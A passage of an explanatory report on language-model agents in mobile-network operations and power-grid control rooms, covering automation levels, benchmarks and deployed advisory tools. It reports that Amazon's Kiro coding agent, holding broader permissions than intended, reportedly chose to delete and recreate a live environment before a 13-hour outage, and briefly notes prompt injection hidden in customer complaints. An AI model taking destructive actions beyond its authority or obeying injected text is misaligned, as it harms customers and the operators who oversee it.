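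Other researchers have tried using language models to resolve conflicts between aircraft. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) summarises some studies in which a conventional program calculates safe manoeuvres and the language model only filters or ranks them according to the controller's wishes. This limits the harm a hallucination can do, since every option the model is given is already safe. In other studies, the model issues commands directly, but only in simulation. Recurring problems include slow answers, hallucinations and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

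Software can also transcribe radio calls and pick out the callsign, command and value. A low word error rate can be misleading, because a system that gets 95% of words right will transcribe a 12-word instruction perfectly only 54% of the time if its errors are independent. Some errors, such as a missed "good morning", are harmless, but a wrong digit in an altitude might not be.

*CHATATC* (Abdulhak, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained on more than 80,000 records of ground delay programmes, which hold aircraft at their departure airports when the destination can't handle all the arrivals. Staff can ask the model about past programmes while planning traffic. The team, which included a member of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), deliberately kept it away from safety-critical work.

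Aviation regulators are also moving gradually. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use, and favours starting with lower-risk applications. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency divides AI into three levels: assistance to a person, teamwork between person and machine, and advanced automation. Its 2024 guidance covers the first two. Both documents concern how to assess AI, and neither authorises a language model to keep aircraft apart.

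## Telephone and data networks: language-model agents in operations

Mobile operators already let conventional software adjust their networks without human approval. They now want agents built on language models to do work that still needs engineers, such as working out why part of a city has lost signal. If an agent makes such a fault worse, thousands of people may be unable to call an ambulance.

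### What running a mobile network involves

A phone connects by radio to a base station, and the base stations together form the radio access network. A transport network of fibre and microwave links carries their traffic to the core network, where computers identify customers, connect calls and pass data to the internet.

Staff in an operations centre monitor the network. Equipment sends an alarm when it detects a problem, and one fault can trigger many alarms. If a fibre link to 40 base stations breaks, all 40 may report a lost connection, and the staff have to work out that they need only one repair crew.

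They also adjust equipment that isn't faulty. An antenna 30 metres above the ground and tilted down by 6 degrees points at the ground about 290 metres away. At 2 degrees it points about 860 metres away, so it can help cover for a neighbouring base station that has lost power. But it then has to share its capacity among more phones, and it may interfere with other base stations.

These adjustments can conflict. Power-saving software may switch off equipment at night just as a crowd gathers for a midnight event. The US operator T-Mobile built a module that checks actual traffic in such cases and overrides the power saving if necessary, according to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile claims Level 4.5 autonomy with new AI-powered Dynamic CX* (2026).

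### The scale from manual to fully autonomous

TM Forum, an association of telecom companies and their suppliers, grades network automation on a six-level scale that resembles the one for cars. The descriptions of the higher levels here follow the NGMN Alliance's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a paper that sets out the views of mobile operators:

| Level | Name | Who does what |
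|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People run the network, with software to help them monitor it |
| 1 | Assisted | Software carries out some repetitive steps that people have set up |
| 2 | Partial | Software automates some tasks within one part of the network |
| 3 | Conditional | Software follows rules to handle more of the work, but people approve major decisions and coordinate between parts of the network |
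| 4 | High | Software decides and acts across the network within limits set by the operator, and people handle exceptions |
| 5 | Full | Software runs everything, including situations nobody foresaw |

Level 2 roughly corresponds to advisory use, Level 3 to approved action and Level 4 to closed-loop control. The levels describe how much the software does without people, so a task can reach Level 4 without a language model.

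### One fault, from alarm to repair

Suppose customers near a stadium complain that their video calls keep freezing. In the NGMN Alliance's example of a Level 4 system, a supervising agent reads the complaint and asks an agent for the radio network to investigate. The radio agent can pass parts of the job to more specialised agents. It reports a probable cause in the radio network, but with limited confidence, so the supervising agent also asks an agent for the core network. If the two name different causes, the supervising agent compares their evidence and chooses one.

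Suppose the cause is an overloaded link. Link A can carry 10 gigabits a second, but phones are trying to send 11 through it. Link B has the same capacity and carries 7. One plan moves 2 gigabits a second from A to B, which leaves 9 on each. Another moves 4, which would relieve A but overload B with 11.

The agent can test both plans in a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the network. In the simulation, the second plan only moves the overload, so the agent drops it. But a digital twin is accurate only if its records are. If link B can carry only 8 gigabits a second because someone replaced a part and didn't update the inventory, the first plan will pass the test and then fail on the real network. Bad records are a common problem. TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence* describes a report from the research arm of the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. The report urges operators to clean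 up their inventories and measurements before they rely on agents.

Next, ordinary software checks that the plan stays within the operator's rules. A low-risk change can go ahead automatically, but an engineer has to approve a risky one. The network's existing control software then moves the traffic and measures the load on both links. If calls are still freezing, the control software restores the old settings, and the agent tries another plan or alerts an engineer.

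Engineers can't always restore the old settings, because a bad change to a router can cut the connection they would use to correct it. Some routers therefore undo a change automatically unless someone confirms it within a few minutes. Restoring the settings also can't undo the harm to callers who couldn't reach the emergency services in the meantime.

Nvidia's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* describes a similar loop for a backbone network, which carries traffic between cities. One agent produces a ranked list of repairs. Another applies the chosen one, monitors the measurements and tries a different plan if the network doesn't recover. The example runs on a simulated network, so it doesn't show how often the loop would succeed in a real one.

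### Where the language model acts

Gao and Du (2026), in *Agentic Telecom LLM*, an article published by the Chinese equipment maker ZTE, divide the work between two models. A language model interprets requests and plans the steps. A second model, built for structured data, handles measurements, predictions and the map of which equipment connects to which. Applied to the stadium fault, the division looks roughly like this:

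| Step | Language model | Conventional software |
|---|---|---|
| Group the alarms | Reads complaints and engineers' notes | Matches alarms against the map of the network |
| Find the cause | Plans the investigation and compares explanations | Spots unusual measurements and similar past faults |
| Choose a repair | Drafts plans and explains their drawbacks | Calculates routes, loads and antenna settings |
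| Test it | Requests the simulation and interprets the result | Runs the simulation |
| Approve and apply it | Summarises the change for an engineer | Checks rules and permissions, then sends the commands |
| Check the result | Decides what to try next | Measures the network and restores old settings |

Speed is one reason for this division. Some radio software has to react within 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and a language model may need several seconds just to write a plan. The NGMN Alliance expects agents to make the slower decisions and to use the existing radio software as a tool.

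Gao and Du claim that this kind of system cuts recovery time by more than 80%, but they don't name a network where anyone measured it.

The language model also introduces a new weakness, prompt injection. An agent that reads customers' complaints could encounter an injection in one of them, as Google's home assistant did in calendar invitations.

### The 30,000 antenna changes

In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern cut power to more than a million customers in the United States. T-Mobile's chief technology officer, John Saw, said the company's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep people connected (Fierce Network, *MWC 2026*, 2026). At two minutes per adjustment, an engineer would have needed 1,000 hours to do the same work.

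A language model probably had no part in these adjustments. Saw credited the company's *self-organizing network*, a kind of automation that operators used before they had language models. T-Mobile's updates during the storm, in *T‑Mobile’s Readiness in Motion as Widespread Winter Storm Fern Approaches* (2026), say that this system uses "AI, data and automation" to shift antenna angles and reroute signals, and don't mention a language model. Saw also talked about turning the network into a giant platform for AI agents, but he presented this as a vision. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, an article about agents, describes that vision and the 30,000 changes in consecutive paragraphs, so a reader could easily conclude that agents made the changes.

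It's also unclear how much the adjustments helped. Saw said 68% of customers were able to reconnect within an hour and 98% within eight hours, but T-Mobile had also sent out more than 1,000 extra portable generators. The company gives no figures for a similar storm without the automatic adjustments.

### Why the adoption figures disagree

In November 2025, TM Forum presented 37 certifications for progress towards Level 4, and in its March 2026 report it described "significant change" in the industry. But in its survey of 125 people at 80 companies, only 21% rated their company as a whole at Level 3 or above, up from 19% a year earlier.

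Tejas Rao, managing director at the consulting firm Accenture, gave a bleaker estimate and said that about 79% of operators were still at Level 0 or 1, according to Fierce Network's article *Accenture*. In TM Forum's survey, 79% were also in the lower group, but that group includes Level 2.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between the results. The IBM Institute for Business Value, in research with TM Forum, found an average level of 1.9 across the parts of operators' networks. If 79% of operators were at Level 1 or below, the average couldn't be higher than 1.84, even if all the others were at Level 5. The surveys must have covered different companies or graded them differently. Accenture itself describes telecom companies as being in the "intermediate stages" of the scale, which is hard to reconcile with Rao's figure.

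Forecasts from the same survey can also look different depending on which figures an article quotes. Rao said that 22% expected to reach Level 4 by 2030 and gave a figure of 10% for Level 5. Accenture writes that one in three expects to reach Level 4 or 5, which is about the sum of Rao's two figures.

Much of the confusion comes from comparing single tasks with whole networks. The Spanish operator Telefónica finished 2025 with 12 uses at Level 4, according to TelecomLead's *Telefonica advances AI-powered networks with 12 Level 4 autonomous network use cases*. They include planning where to lay fibre in Spain, repairing faults in the core network in Brazil and upgrading core software in Germany while it is running. But Telefónica is aiming for an average level of only 3.75 by 2028, and it doesn't expect to reach Level 4 across the three countries until 2030. An operator with 12 tasks at Level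 4 and 88 at Level 2 would average 2.24 and could still truthfully advertise 12 Level 4 uses. It is unclear from the list which of Telefónica's uses rely on a language model.

The same distinction explains why Bain, another consulting firm, reported that 20% of operators had reached Level 4 or 5 "in select domains", while the IBM institute found only 6% at Level 4.

Companies also grade themselves using TM Forum's evaluation tool, according to Bain. TM Forum has found the tool too subjective and is revising it. TM Forum has also started a service that validates companies' assessments, according to Fierce Network's *TM Forum launches first industry validation for autonomous network progress*.

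T-Mobile shows how loose a self-assessment can be. The company claims Level 4.5 for Dynamic CX, software that prepares the network for concerts, matches and other gatherings. Its chief network officer, Ankur Kapoor, said he would call it Level 5 once his team could identify 99% of such events in advance, up from just over 95%. Identifying more events is a useful goal, but the scale is supposed to measure how much the network does without people.

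### How well models diagnose faults

The GSMA tests language models on telecom tasks. In the second round of its benchmarks, the model that scored best at diagnosing faults was a version of Google's Gemma that the US operator AT&T had fine-tuned (trained further on specialist examples). Operators may therefore not need the largest models for this task.

The fault-finding test, TeleLogs, has 586 cases, according to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. At that size, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so small leads are weak evidence that one model is better than another. The cases are synthetic but based on real network data, as Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University announces new telecom AI model benchmarks* explains.

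*Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (Sengupta, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing benchmarks for relying on multiple-choice questions. An engineer diagnosing a real fault doesn't have a list of answers that includes the right one, so the model has to explain the cause and recommend a repair in its own words. It should also recognise when there isn't enough evidence to do either.

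Models did much worse at turning a request into settings. In the TeleYAML test, models write configuration files for the core network from requests, such as one to reserve capacity for a certain group of customers. Even the top models scored under 30. A small error can make such a file unusable, because the equipment accepts only exact field names and permitted values. The GSMA recommends combining general models with specialised components, which fits the division of labour that Gao and Du propose.

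The GSMA has since launched a third edition of its leaderboard, according to Middle East AI News' *Open Telco AI Leaderboard Release 3 launched at MWC Barcelona*. Newer models may well do better. But these benchmarks test single answers, not complete systems, which might catch a bad file before it reaches the network or might diagnose a fault correctly and then choose a harmful repair.

### The operators' case for agents, and their doubts

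The NGMN Alliance argues that rules work well until something unexpected happens. An engineer then has to investigate and perhaps write a new script. Separate teams usually automate the radio, transport and core networks, so a fault that involves several of them still takes a lot of manual coordination. An agent could gather evidence from all three and choose among the existing tools, which should shorten outages and reduce costs.

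China Mobile says that reaching Level 4 in its operations centres cut the average time to resolve faults and complaints by 30% and the staff needed for this work by more than 30%. Crawshaw (2025), in *Embracing Agentic AI to reach Autonomous Network Level 4*, adds that AI agents in several provinces made the company's handling of alarms and complaints over 60% more efficient and raised the accuracy of their analysis to over 90%. Up to one analysis in ten may still be wrong, so the checks that follow matter a great deal. China Mobile is also describing its own programme, and Crawshaw doesn't explain how the company measured accuracy.

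Accuracy is the first concern for operators too. The NGMN Alliance says accuracy problems limit large-scale adoption, and warns that agents can produce hallucinated commands. It wants a separate check on every command before it reaches live equipment, and a kill switch that lets operators shut an agent down in an orderly way. An agent that stopped halfway through moving traffic between two links could leave customers worse off than if it had finished.

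The alliance proposes that an agent start under supervision and gradually gain authority if its changes succeed. But a good record on one task may not carry over to another. For example, an agent that has adjusted thousands of antennas hasn't shown that it can safely change a router in the core network. An agent that keeps learning may also change so much that it would no longer pass the test it took before entering service. The industry hasn't agreed on how to measure an agent's trustworthiness. The alliance also finds that current frameworks don't adequately explain how engineers should override an agent while it is working.

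Nvidia, which sells the chips and software that agents run on, claims that model quality is no longer the constraint. The NGMN Alliance partly agrees, arguing that commercial use will depend less on the capability of individual models than on common standards and supporting systems. The TeleYAML scores cast doubt on Nvidia's claim, at least for agents that write their own configuration files. Weakness at writing these files matters less if the agent only chooses among tested programs.

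Crawshaw, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, recommends rules and scripts for routine work and agents for complex problems. This is sensible, since scripts are cheaper and more predictable than agents. But it means agents handle the unusual faults, and operators have the fewest past cases of these to test them on. Human approval is probably most valuable for such faults, but it also takes longest, because the engineer has to understand an unfamiliar problem before judging the agent's solution.

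### The outages at Amazon

An outage at Amazon illustrates the risk of giving an AI agent permission to change a live system. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, failed in one of its two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The newspaper's unnamed sources said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Reuters report by Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh.

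Kiro normally needs approval from two people to put changes into effect. In this case it had the permissions of the engineer using it, and a human error had made these broader than expected, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026).

Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It attributes the interruption to user error, a role with the wrong access rights, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It calls the event brief and extremely limited, and says it affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. Amazon also says no customers contacted it about the interruption, and that the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage is "entirely false". In its statement, Amazon doesn't say how long the interruption lasted or whether Kiro deleted anything.

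Both explanations could be true. Narrower access rights would have prevented the outage whatever Kiro decided. But if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent also chose to delete a working system. An ordinary script deletes something only if its author wrote that step, and an engineer with the same access might have stopped to ask whether the deletion was a good idea.

Amazon now requires a colleague's review for access to live systems. The NGMN Alliance proposes addressing the problem earlier by giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires, which would expire when the task ends. An agent diagnosing a fault could then read measurements but not delete anything, even if the engineer who started it had permission to.

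The December outage doesn't show that agents are more dangerous than older automation. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed an earlier outage on a bug in conventional automation software. A fair comparison would need data on how many changes each kind of software made and how many went wrong, which Amazon hasn't published.

In March 2026, the Financial Times linked AI tools to several outages on Amazon's shopping website, which is separate from AWS. According to Tom's Hardware, a briefing note for an internal meeting had mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes". Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the reference was deleted before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed bad advice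 that it had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

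## Power grids: language models in the control room

A bad decision on a power grid can black out a city before anyone can reverse it, and restoring the supply can take hours or days, whereas a mobile operator can usually undo a bad change to its network. Grid operators have so far used language models mainly to search procedures, review maintenance plans and run studies, while people decide what to switch.

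### Balancing supply and demand

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal value, which is 60 cycles a second in North America. If the frequency drops too far, automatic equipment cuts off some customers to prevent a wider blackout.

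Conventional software corrects small imbalances between supply and demand every few seconds, while operators in the control room look further ahead. They need to know how much demand to expect, schedule power stations to meet it, and work out which lines will carry the power (Choi, Jain and colleagues, *eGridGPT*, 2024). Demand can exceed even a cautious forecast. In February 2021, record cold in Texas pushed demand to 69 gigawatts, 2 gigawatts above the forecast for an extreme winter (Kroposki, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*).

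Operators rely on two main computer systems. One, called SCADA, collects measurements and sends commands to switches. The other, the energy management system, uses those measurements to calculate the state of the whole grid and what would happen if part of it failed.

### Preparing for the loss of any one element

A grid should stay within its limits after it loses any one line, transformer or generator. Engineers call this the N-1 rule, where N is the number of elements in service.

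Suppose two identical lines supply a town with 150 megawatts (MW). Each can safely carry 100 MW and normally carries 75 MW. If lightning knocks out one line, the other has to carry all 150 MW. It heats up and sags, and if nobody reduces the load, protective equipment disconnects it too and the town loses power.

Operators therefore act before anything fails. They could have a power station in the town produce 50 MW and reduce output elsewhere by the same amount. The two lines would then carry a total of 100 MW, which either could carry alone. If the local station is more expensive to run, this precaution costs money every day, even though on most days neither line fails.

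Electricity in a grid spreads over every available path, so losing one line changes the flow on many others. Software has to calculate the effects of each failure separately. A test grid with 46 lines has 46 possible single-line failures and 1,035 pairs. Operators need to consider pairs because, after one line fails, they have to prepare for the loss of another.

### Answering from memory or running the calculation

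A *power-flow program* calculates the voltage at every junction of the grid, called a bus, and uses the voltages to work out the flow on each line. One textbook method, Gauss-Seidel, starts with a guess and improves the voltage *V* at each bus *i* with this formula:

*V*ᵢ = [(*P*ᵢ − j*Q*ᵢ) / conj(*V*ᵢ) − Σⱼ *Y*ᵢⱼ*V*ⱼ] / *Y*ᵢᵢ

*P*, the real power entering the bus, does useful work, and *Q*, the reactive power, helps to hold up the voltage. The *Y* values describe the lines, and the sum covers the other buses. Voltages are complex numbers, with a size and an angle, and "conj" reverses the sign of the angle. The program cycles through all the buses until the voltages stop changing.

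If an operator asks a language model whether the town's supply is secure, a model that answers from memory might note that each line carries only 75 of its 100 MW and reply that the supply is secure. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "false-safe" conclusion, an unsupported claim that an unsafe case is safe. A good model would probably get this example right, because it only has to add 75 and 75 to see that one line would be overloaded if the other failed, but it can't do the same for a grid with hundreds of lines.

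A model connected to a power-flow program can instead request a simulation without line A. The program uses the laws of physics to calculate that line B would carry 150 MW, and the model reports the overload. The model can still request a simulation of the wrong line, use yesterday's network data or leave the overload out of its summary.

Chen, Huang and Sun (2026) tested models without a conventional program to do the calculation in *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation*. Each model had to use the Gauss-Seidel method to find how much power the main generator supplied in a grid with only three buses. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 5% of the right answer in 54% of 50 cases, and within 1% in only 10%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% in about 38%. When the prompt gave a written procedure and asked for every round of the calculation, Gemini came within 5% in only 16% or 22% of cases,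 depending on the format. But in a repeat with 100 new cases, Gemini did best when it had to show its steps, at 53%. Newer models may well do better, but there is little reason to use one for a calculation that an ordinary program does correctly in a fraction of a second.

### Error rates on grid questions

Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) put 200 questions to ten models in *PS-HalluBench*, again without tools. Two of the researchers graded every answer without knowing which model wrote it.

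| What the question tests | Correct, average of ten models | Correct, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and finding the best option | 31.0% | 60.0% |
| Which parts of the grid connect to each other | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Which operating limits the grid would break | 21.8% | 62.5% |
| Spotting a false assumption in the question | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Noticing that information is missing | 58.8% | 87.5% |
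| All questions | 39.4% | 73.5% |

The averages understate how well the best models did, because several of the ten were small or old. Still, GPT-5.4 got 15 of 40 questions about operating limits wrong, and these questions matter most for the N-1 rule. The ten models also correctly declined to answer unanswerable questions only 41% of the time. One such question asked for the direction of real power on a line given the size of the voltage at each end, which is impossible to work out without the voltage angles.

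When GPT-5.4 received verified data on the test grids, its score on connections rose from 70% to 97.5%, leaving one question in 40 wrong.

In another experiment, GPT-5.4 had to choose the best places for small generators on a local network. Without tools, it found the best arrangement in 20% of 40 cases. When it could test ten proposals with a power-flow program, two at a time, and learn from the results, it succeeded in 70%. A simple rule using the same program succeeded in 55%, but it took about a fortieth of a second, while the language model took over seven minutes. At the rule's speed, testing all 2,278 arrangements in the largest case would take roughly six seconds and guarantee finding the best one.

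Models also do much better when they can write and run their own code. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) gave agents 41 small engineering tasks and used ordinary software to check the answers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, produced workable solutions to 40, and to all 41 in a second set with new numbers. Cheaper models averaged between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1, depending partly on the software around them. One error was a fault current a thousand times too small, which could lead an engineer to choose a circuit breaker that couldn't interrupt a real fault.

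The benchmark also contained an error. Three agents agreed on which section of a line had failed, but the checking software marked them all wrong. Trashchenkov investigated and found that the agents were right. He had derived the reference answers from the same code as the checks, so his own tests couldn't have found the mistake.

*PowerBench* (2026) reports that agents did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several. In many of the failures, the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed but still didn't answer correctly.

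### Finding the most dangerous failures

Mylonas and colleagues tested agents on a task closer to an operator's work. On the test grid with 46 lines, each agent had to find the 20 most dangerous pairs of line failures out of 1,035, but could run exact calculations on only 80 pairs. It could also use tools that ranked the pairs by quicker, rougher methods.

The best language model, GPT-5.5, found on average 30% of the 20 worst pairs of lines. A simple script found 52% by checking the pairs whose lines already carried the most power. GPT-5.5 had the same ranking and could have matched the script by working down it. Qwen3.5, which ran on the researchers' own computers, found 8%, no better than picking pairs at random. Command-R found 13% but submitted its results in only one of eight runs, which cut its score to 2%.

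GPT-5.5's results also varied widely between versions of the grid, and the test included only eight versions. The test left out voltage limits, so it is only a rough guide to a real security study. But it shows that a language model can use its tools without errors and still choose the wrong cases to check.

### California's outage reviews

The clearest example of a language-model system in daily use is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Its staff review requests to take equipment out of service, usually for maintenance. They receive over 500 new requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment each day, and reviewing them takes around 40 hours of staff time.

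The software company OATI built AI Genie with CAISO to help with these reviews. Khuhro describes it in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, his account of a panel at the July 2026 meeting of the IEEE Power & Energy Society, an engineers' association. He is a senior vice president at OATI, so the description comes from the seller. One agent reviews the next day's requests each night, compares them with past cases and flags anything unusual. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources. A third monitors the most critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change.

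AI Genie can read the outage system, the procedures and historical data. It advises staff, who see the evidence for each recommendation and make the final decision. The nightly review covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, and Khuhro reports that looking up a procedure now takes seconds instead of minutes. He doesn't say how much of the 40 hours the software saves.

He also gives no error rate, which matters more than the speed. Suppose the software flags 40 of 500 requests. Reviewers will spend more time on those 40, so they may be less likely than before to notice a problem in the other 460. When someone at the panel asked how to test for events that a model misses, the panellists recommended comparing its results with those of older methods, testing each use and region separately, and keeping people involved. CAISO could publish such a comparison, since it has years of past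 requests and knows which ones caused trouble.

At the same panel, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that language models make up data categories and sometimes write queries in the wrong language. His laboratory's design gives agents grid data in a standard format. The agents also run conventional power-flow programs, partly to check their own recommendations. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for utilities, told the panel it is developing tools that interpret alarms and suggest actions while operators keep manual control. Khuhro reports no test results for either project.

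### eGridGPT and its alarm assistant

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, proposed eGridGPT in 2024 as an adviser for control rooms. When an operator asks a question, the system combines it with live measurements and the latest N-1 results, and a language model drafts suggestions. Before the operator sees them, the system tests them on a digital twin of the grid and drops any that would cause serious disruption. The operator can add complications, such as a failed communications link, before choosing among the remaining suggestions. eGridGPT can't carry out any of them itself.

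Choi and colleagues tested only a small part of this design. Control rooms and planning departments often use different names for the same equipment, and staff can spend weeks matching them. A language model did this within minutes. In a simulation of one past event, the power flows calculated with the matched names were very close to those from the control room's own model, but Choi and colleagues don't report how many names the language model matched correctly. They also planned to test eGridGPT on the exam that grid operators have to pass, but give no score. Matching names is useful, but this test is little evidence that the system would give good advice in an emergency.

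By 2026 the laboratory had added an alarm assistant called SEA-IT, which runs on local computers. Kroposki says it has to handle 1,000 alarms an hour. In his mock-up, the assistant summarises the alarms and then asks the operator to approve or reject three actions: restarting a data link, rerunning the power-flow program, and changing the output of power stations.

Running a calculation again is harmless, but changing the output of power stations can cause the emergency the operator is trying to avoid. Before such a change, it would be safer to show the operator its N-1 results and require more than a "yes" to confirm it.

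Neither Kroposki nor Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, gives test results for SEA-IT. Choi lists accuracy, a lack of training data and situations that AI wasn't trained on among the obstacles to its use. Kroposki says the next step is a "fully automated" combination of eGridGPT and the digital twin, but doesn't make clear whether it would only run simulations or also send commands to equipment.

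### GridMind

GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory, lets engineers run grid studies by asking for them in ordinary language. One agent finds the cheapest way to run the power stations within the grid's limits, and another tests the effect of losing each line or transformer. A conventional program does the calculations, and the agents have instructions never to make up a number. The *GridMind* paper also describes an agent that uses weather forecasts to simulate hurricanes.

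The system is advisory, and the published tests used standard test grids, not a live one. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) reports that all six language models tested completed the first kind of study every time. In the second, five models identified the same five critical lines and gave 137% as the worst overload. GPT-5 Mini identified a slightly different set and gave 165%.

The question should have only one answer, but the result depended on which language model was used. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer for this test, so the majority isn't necessarily right. If the 165% is a correct result from the power-flow program, the other five models missed the worst overload. If it isn't, GPT-5 Mini made a mistake in setting up the study or reporting the result, despite the safeguards.

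An example run in the same paper raises a similar doubt, because its summary lists 4,242 MW of demand but only 3,868 MW of generation, and generation has to cover demand plus losses. The agent flagged the gap and recommended checking it, as an engineer would want. The cause may be trivial, since the grid has 54 generators and the summary counts 53. But the study still counted as solved, so Argonne National Laboratory overstates the results when it calls them consistently correct.

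### Models trained on grid data

Some AI models for power grids learn from measurements and simulations instead of text. Developers use a conventional program to solve many thousands of power-flow cases, and a neural network learns from these to predict the results from the demand, the generation and the state of each line. The network can be much faster because it skips the conventional program's repeated rounds of calculation.

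Operators could use that speed to test far more combinations of weather, demand and failures. Kroposki mentions a goal of 1,000 scenarios in half an hour, or 1.8 seconds each. That would be easy for a fast model but might be hard for a detailed simulation of a large grid.

However, the predictions are approximate and may not obey the laws of physics exactly. Suppose that, after a failure, a line with a limit of 100 MW would carry 102 MW. A prediction just 3% too low would put the flow at 99 MW, and the case would be wrongly classed as safe. So besides showing that the average error is small, the developer has to show how often the model misses a broken limit, especially in conditions that were rare in its training data.

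One solution is to have the fast model pick out the worst cases and the conventional program check them. Mylonas and colleagues recommend this kind of final check for learned models too. The check catches false alarms, but it misses dangerous cases that the fast model ranked too low to be checked. In their test, a standard quick approximation that didn't use AI found only 8% of the 20 worst pairs.

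Forecasting is a separate use. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a way to improve forecasts and give operators real-time recommendations. CAISO is testing larger forecasting models to predict each area's spare capacity. According to Khuhro, it is comparing them with older methods and hasn't drawn conclusions yet.

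### The operators' case

Grid operators have more work than they used to, and often less experience. At the IEEE panel, Vikas Singhvi of EPRI said they have to handle more data and weigh more scenarios, while the grid changes faster. Solar and wind output varies with the weather, and data centres add large new loads.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, gives a similar account. John Moura, NERC's director of reliability assessment, says operators and generators now have to do things at a scale and pace they were never designed for, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of NERC's 2026 reliability report. NERC also found measurable improvements in reliability. But the number of its most serious energy emergency alerts rose from six in 2017 to 25 in 2023, according to Choi and colleagues.

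NERC's standards alone run to 1,926 pages, on top of regional rules and each company's own procedures. Helping operators find the right page is probably the best use of a language model in a control room today. Operators can catch a wrong answer fairly easily by reading the cited page, whereas a claim that no other outage needs attention is much harder to check.

### The engineers' objections

The most obvious objection is that language models can give false answers. Argonne's Kibaek Kim replies that GridMind takes all its numbers from tested tools and verifies them. The benchmarks support his point about tools, because models with good data and a power-flow program made far fewer errors. But the program can't check whether the model gave it the right problem to solve, and most of the remaining errors probably come from models giving it the wrong one.

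Utilities are also reluctant to send details of their grids to an AI company, because those details would help an attacker. They can run an open model on their own computers, as eGridGPT does, but it may be weaker. In the test by Chowdhury and colleagues, the best open model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, got 55% right, against 73.5% for GPT-5.4. Larger open models may narrow the gap. Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, averaged 0.93 in one version of Trashchenkov's test. But it needs expensive servers, and Kroposki wants a system that can run on a laptop.

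It is less clear whether utilities may use the cloud. Kroposki lists cloud services as not currently allowed under NERC's cybersecurity standards. Khuhro reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory pointed to ways of running control-room software in the cloud while complying with those standards. OATI avoids the problem by running AI Genie in its own data centres, which it says meet the standards. Its customers then have to trust OATI, rather than an AI company, with their data.

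The loss of skill is harder to prevent. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues warn in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025) that growing reliance on AI could condition people not to understand the grid. Supporters usually reply that operators stay in charge and can override the software, but that safeguard depends on experienced operators, and utilities want these tools partly because such operators are scarce. A reviewer who has never worked through 500 outage requests without help may not recognise a bad recommendation.

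Utilities could reduce this risk by having staff review a random sample of cases before seeing the software's answer. This would keep their skills in use and let the utility measure how often the software is wrong. It would also take some of the time the software saves, so managers under pressure to cut costs may drop it.

### NERC's position and the limits of authority

NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper describes a surge of research and new products as the grid grows more complex. NAES, a power plant services company, reports that NERC has also said AI may support regulatory work and that NERC may consider using it to help monitor compliance. Neither statement gives permission for a language model to operate equipment.

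Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector as of September 2025, and expect standards to develop more slowly than the technology. Existing rules still apply. NAES advises companies to treat AI like any other tool that affects reliability, so that they can trace and review how they use it. Operators also have to document and justify their decisions, and citing a model's recommendation would be a poor justification.

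NERC's cybersecurity standards require background checks and training for people who have access to important grid systems. A post on Energy Central, a forum for the power industry, criticises suggestions that AI agents could qualify for access in a similar way. The writer argues that nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure that a fault won't return in a slightly different form, so an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the main grid. That would still allow agents to advise people. The joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC also advises against leaving safety decisions to language models.

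None of the systems described here lets a large model control grid equipment without approval. AI Genie includes what Khuhro calls autonomous agents, which can start analyses and alerts on their own but not switching operations. In June 2026, Trashchenkov described the use of language-model agents in power engineering as "almost entirely experimental rather than deployed". These accounts contain no evidence that any utility is testing control without approval, though one could be running a trial it hasn't publicised.

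This may change as the tools improve. Utility Dive reports concerns that AI could bypass human decisions and cause the failures it is supposed to prevent. Marc Spieler of Nvidia replied, in the article's paraphrase, that people will stay in the loop "for now". Stewart and colleagues suggest limiting automation according to the possible harm. They say a report on a customer's energy use can be largely automatic, while a system that disconnects equipment may need a fallback and manual control.

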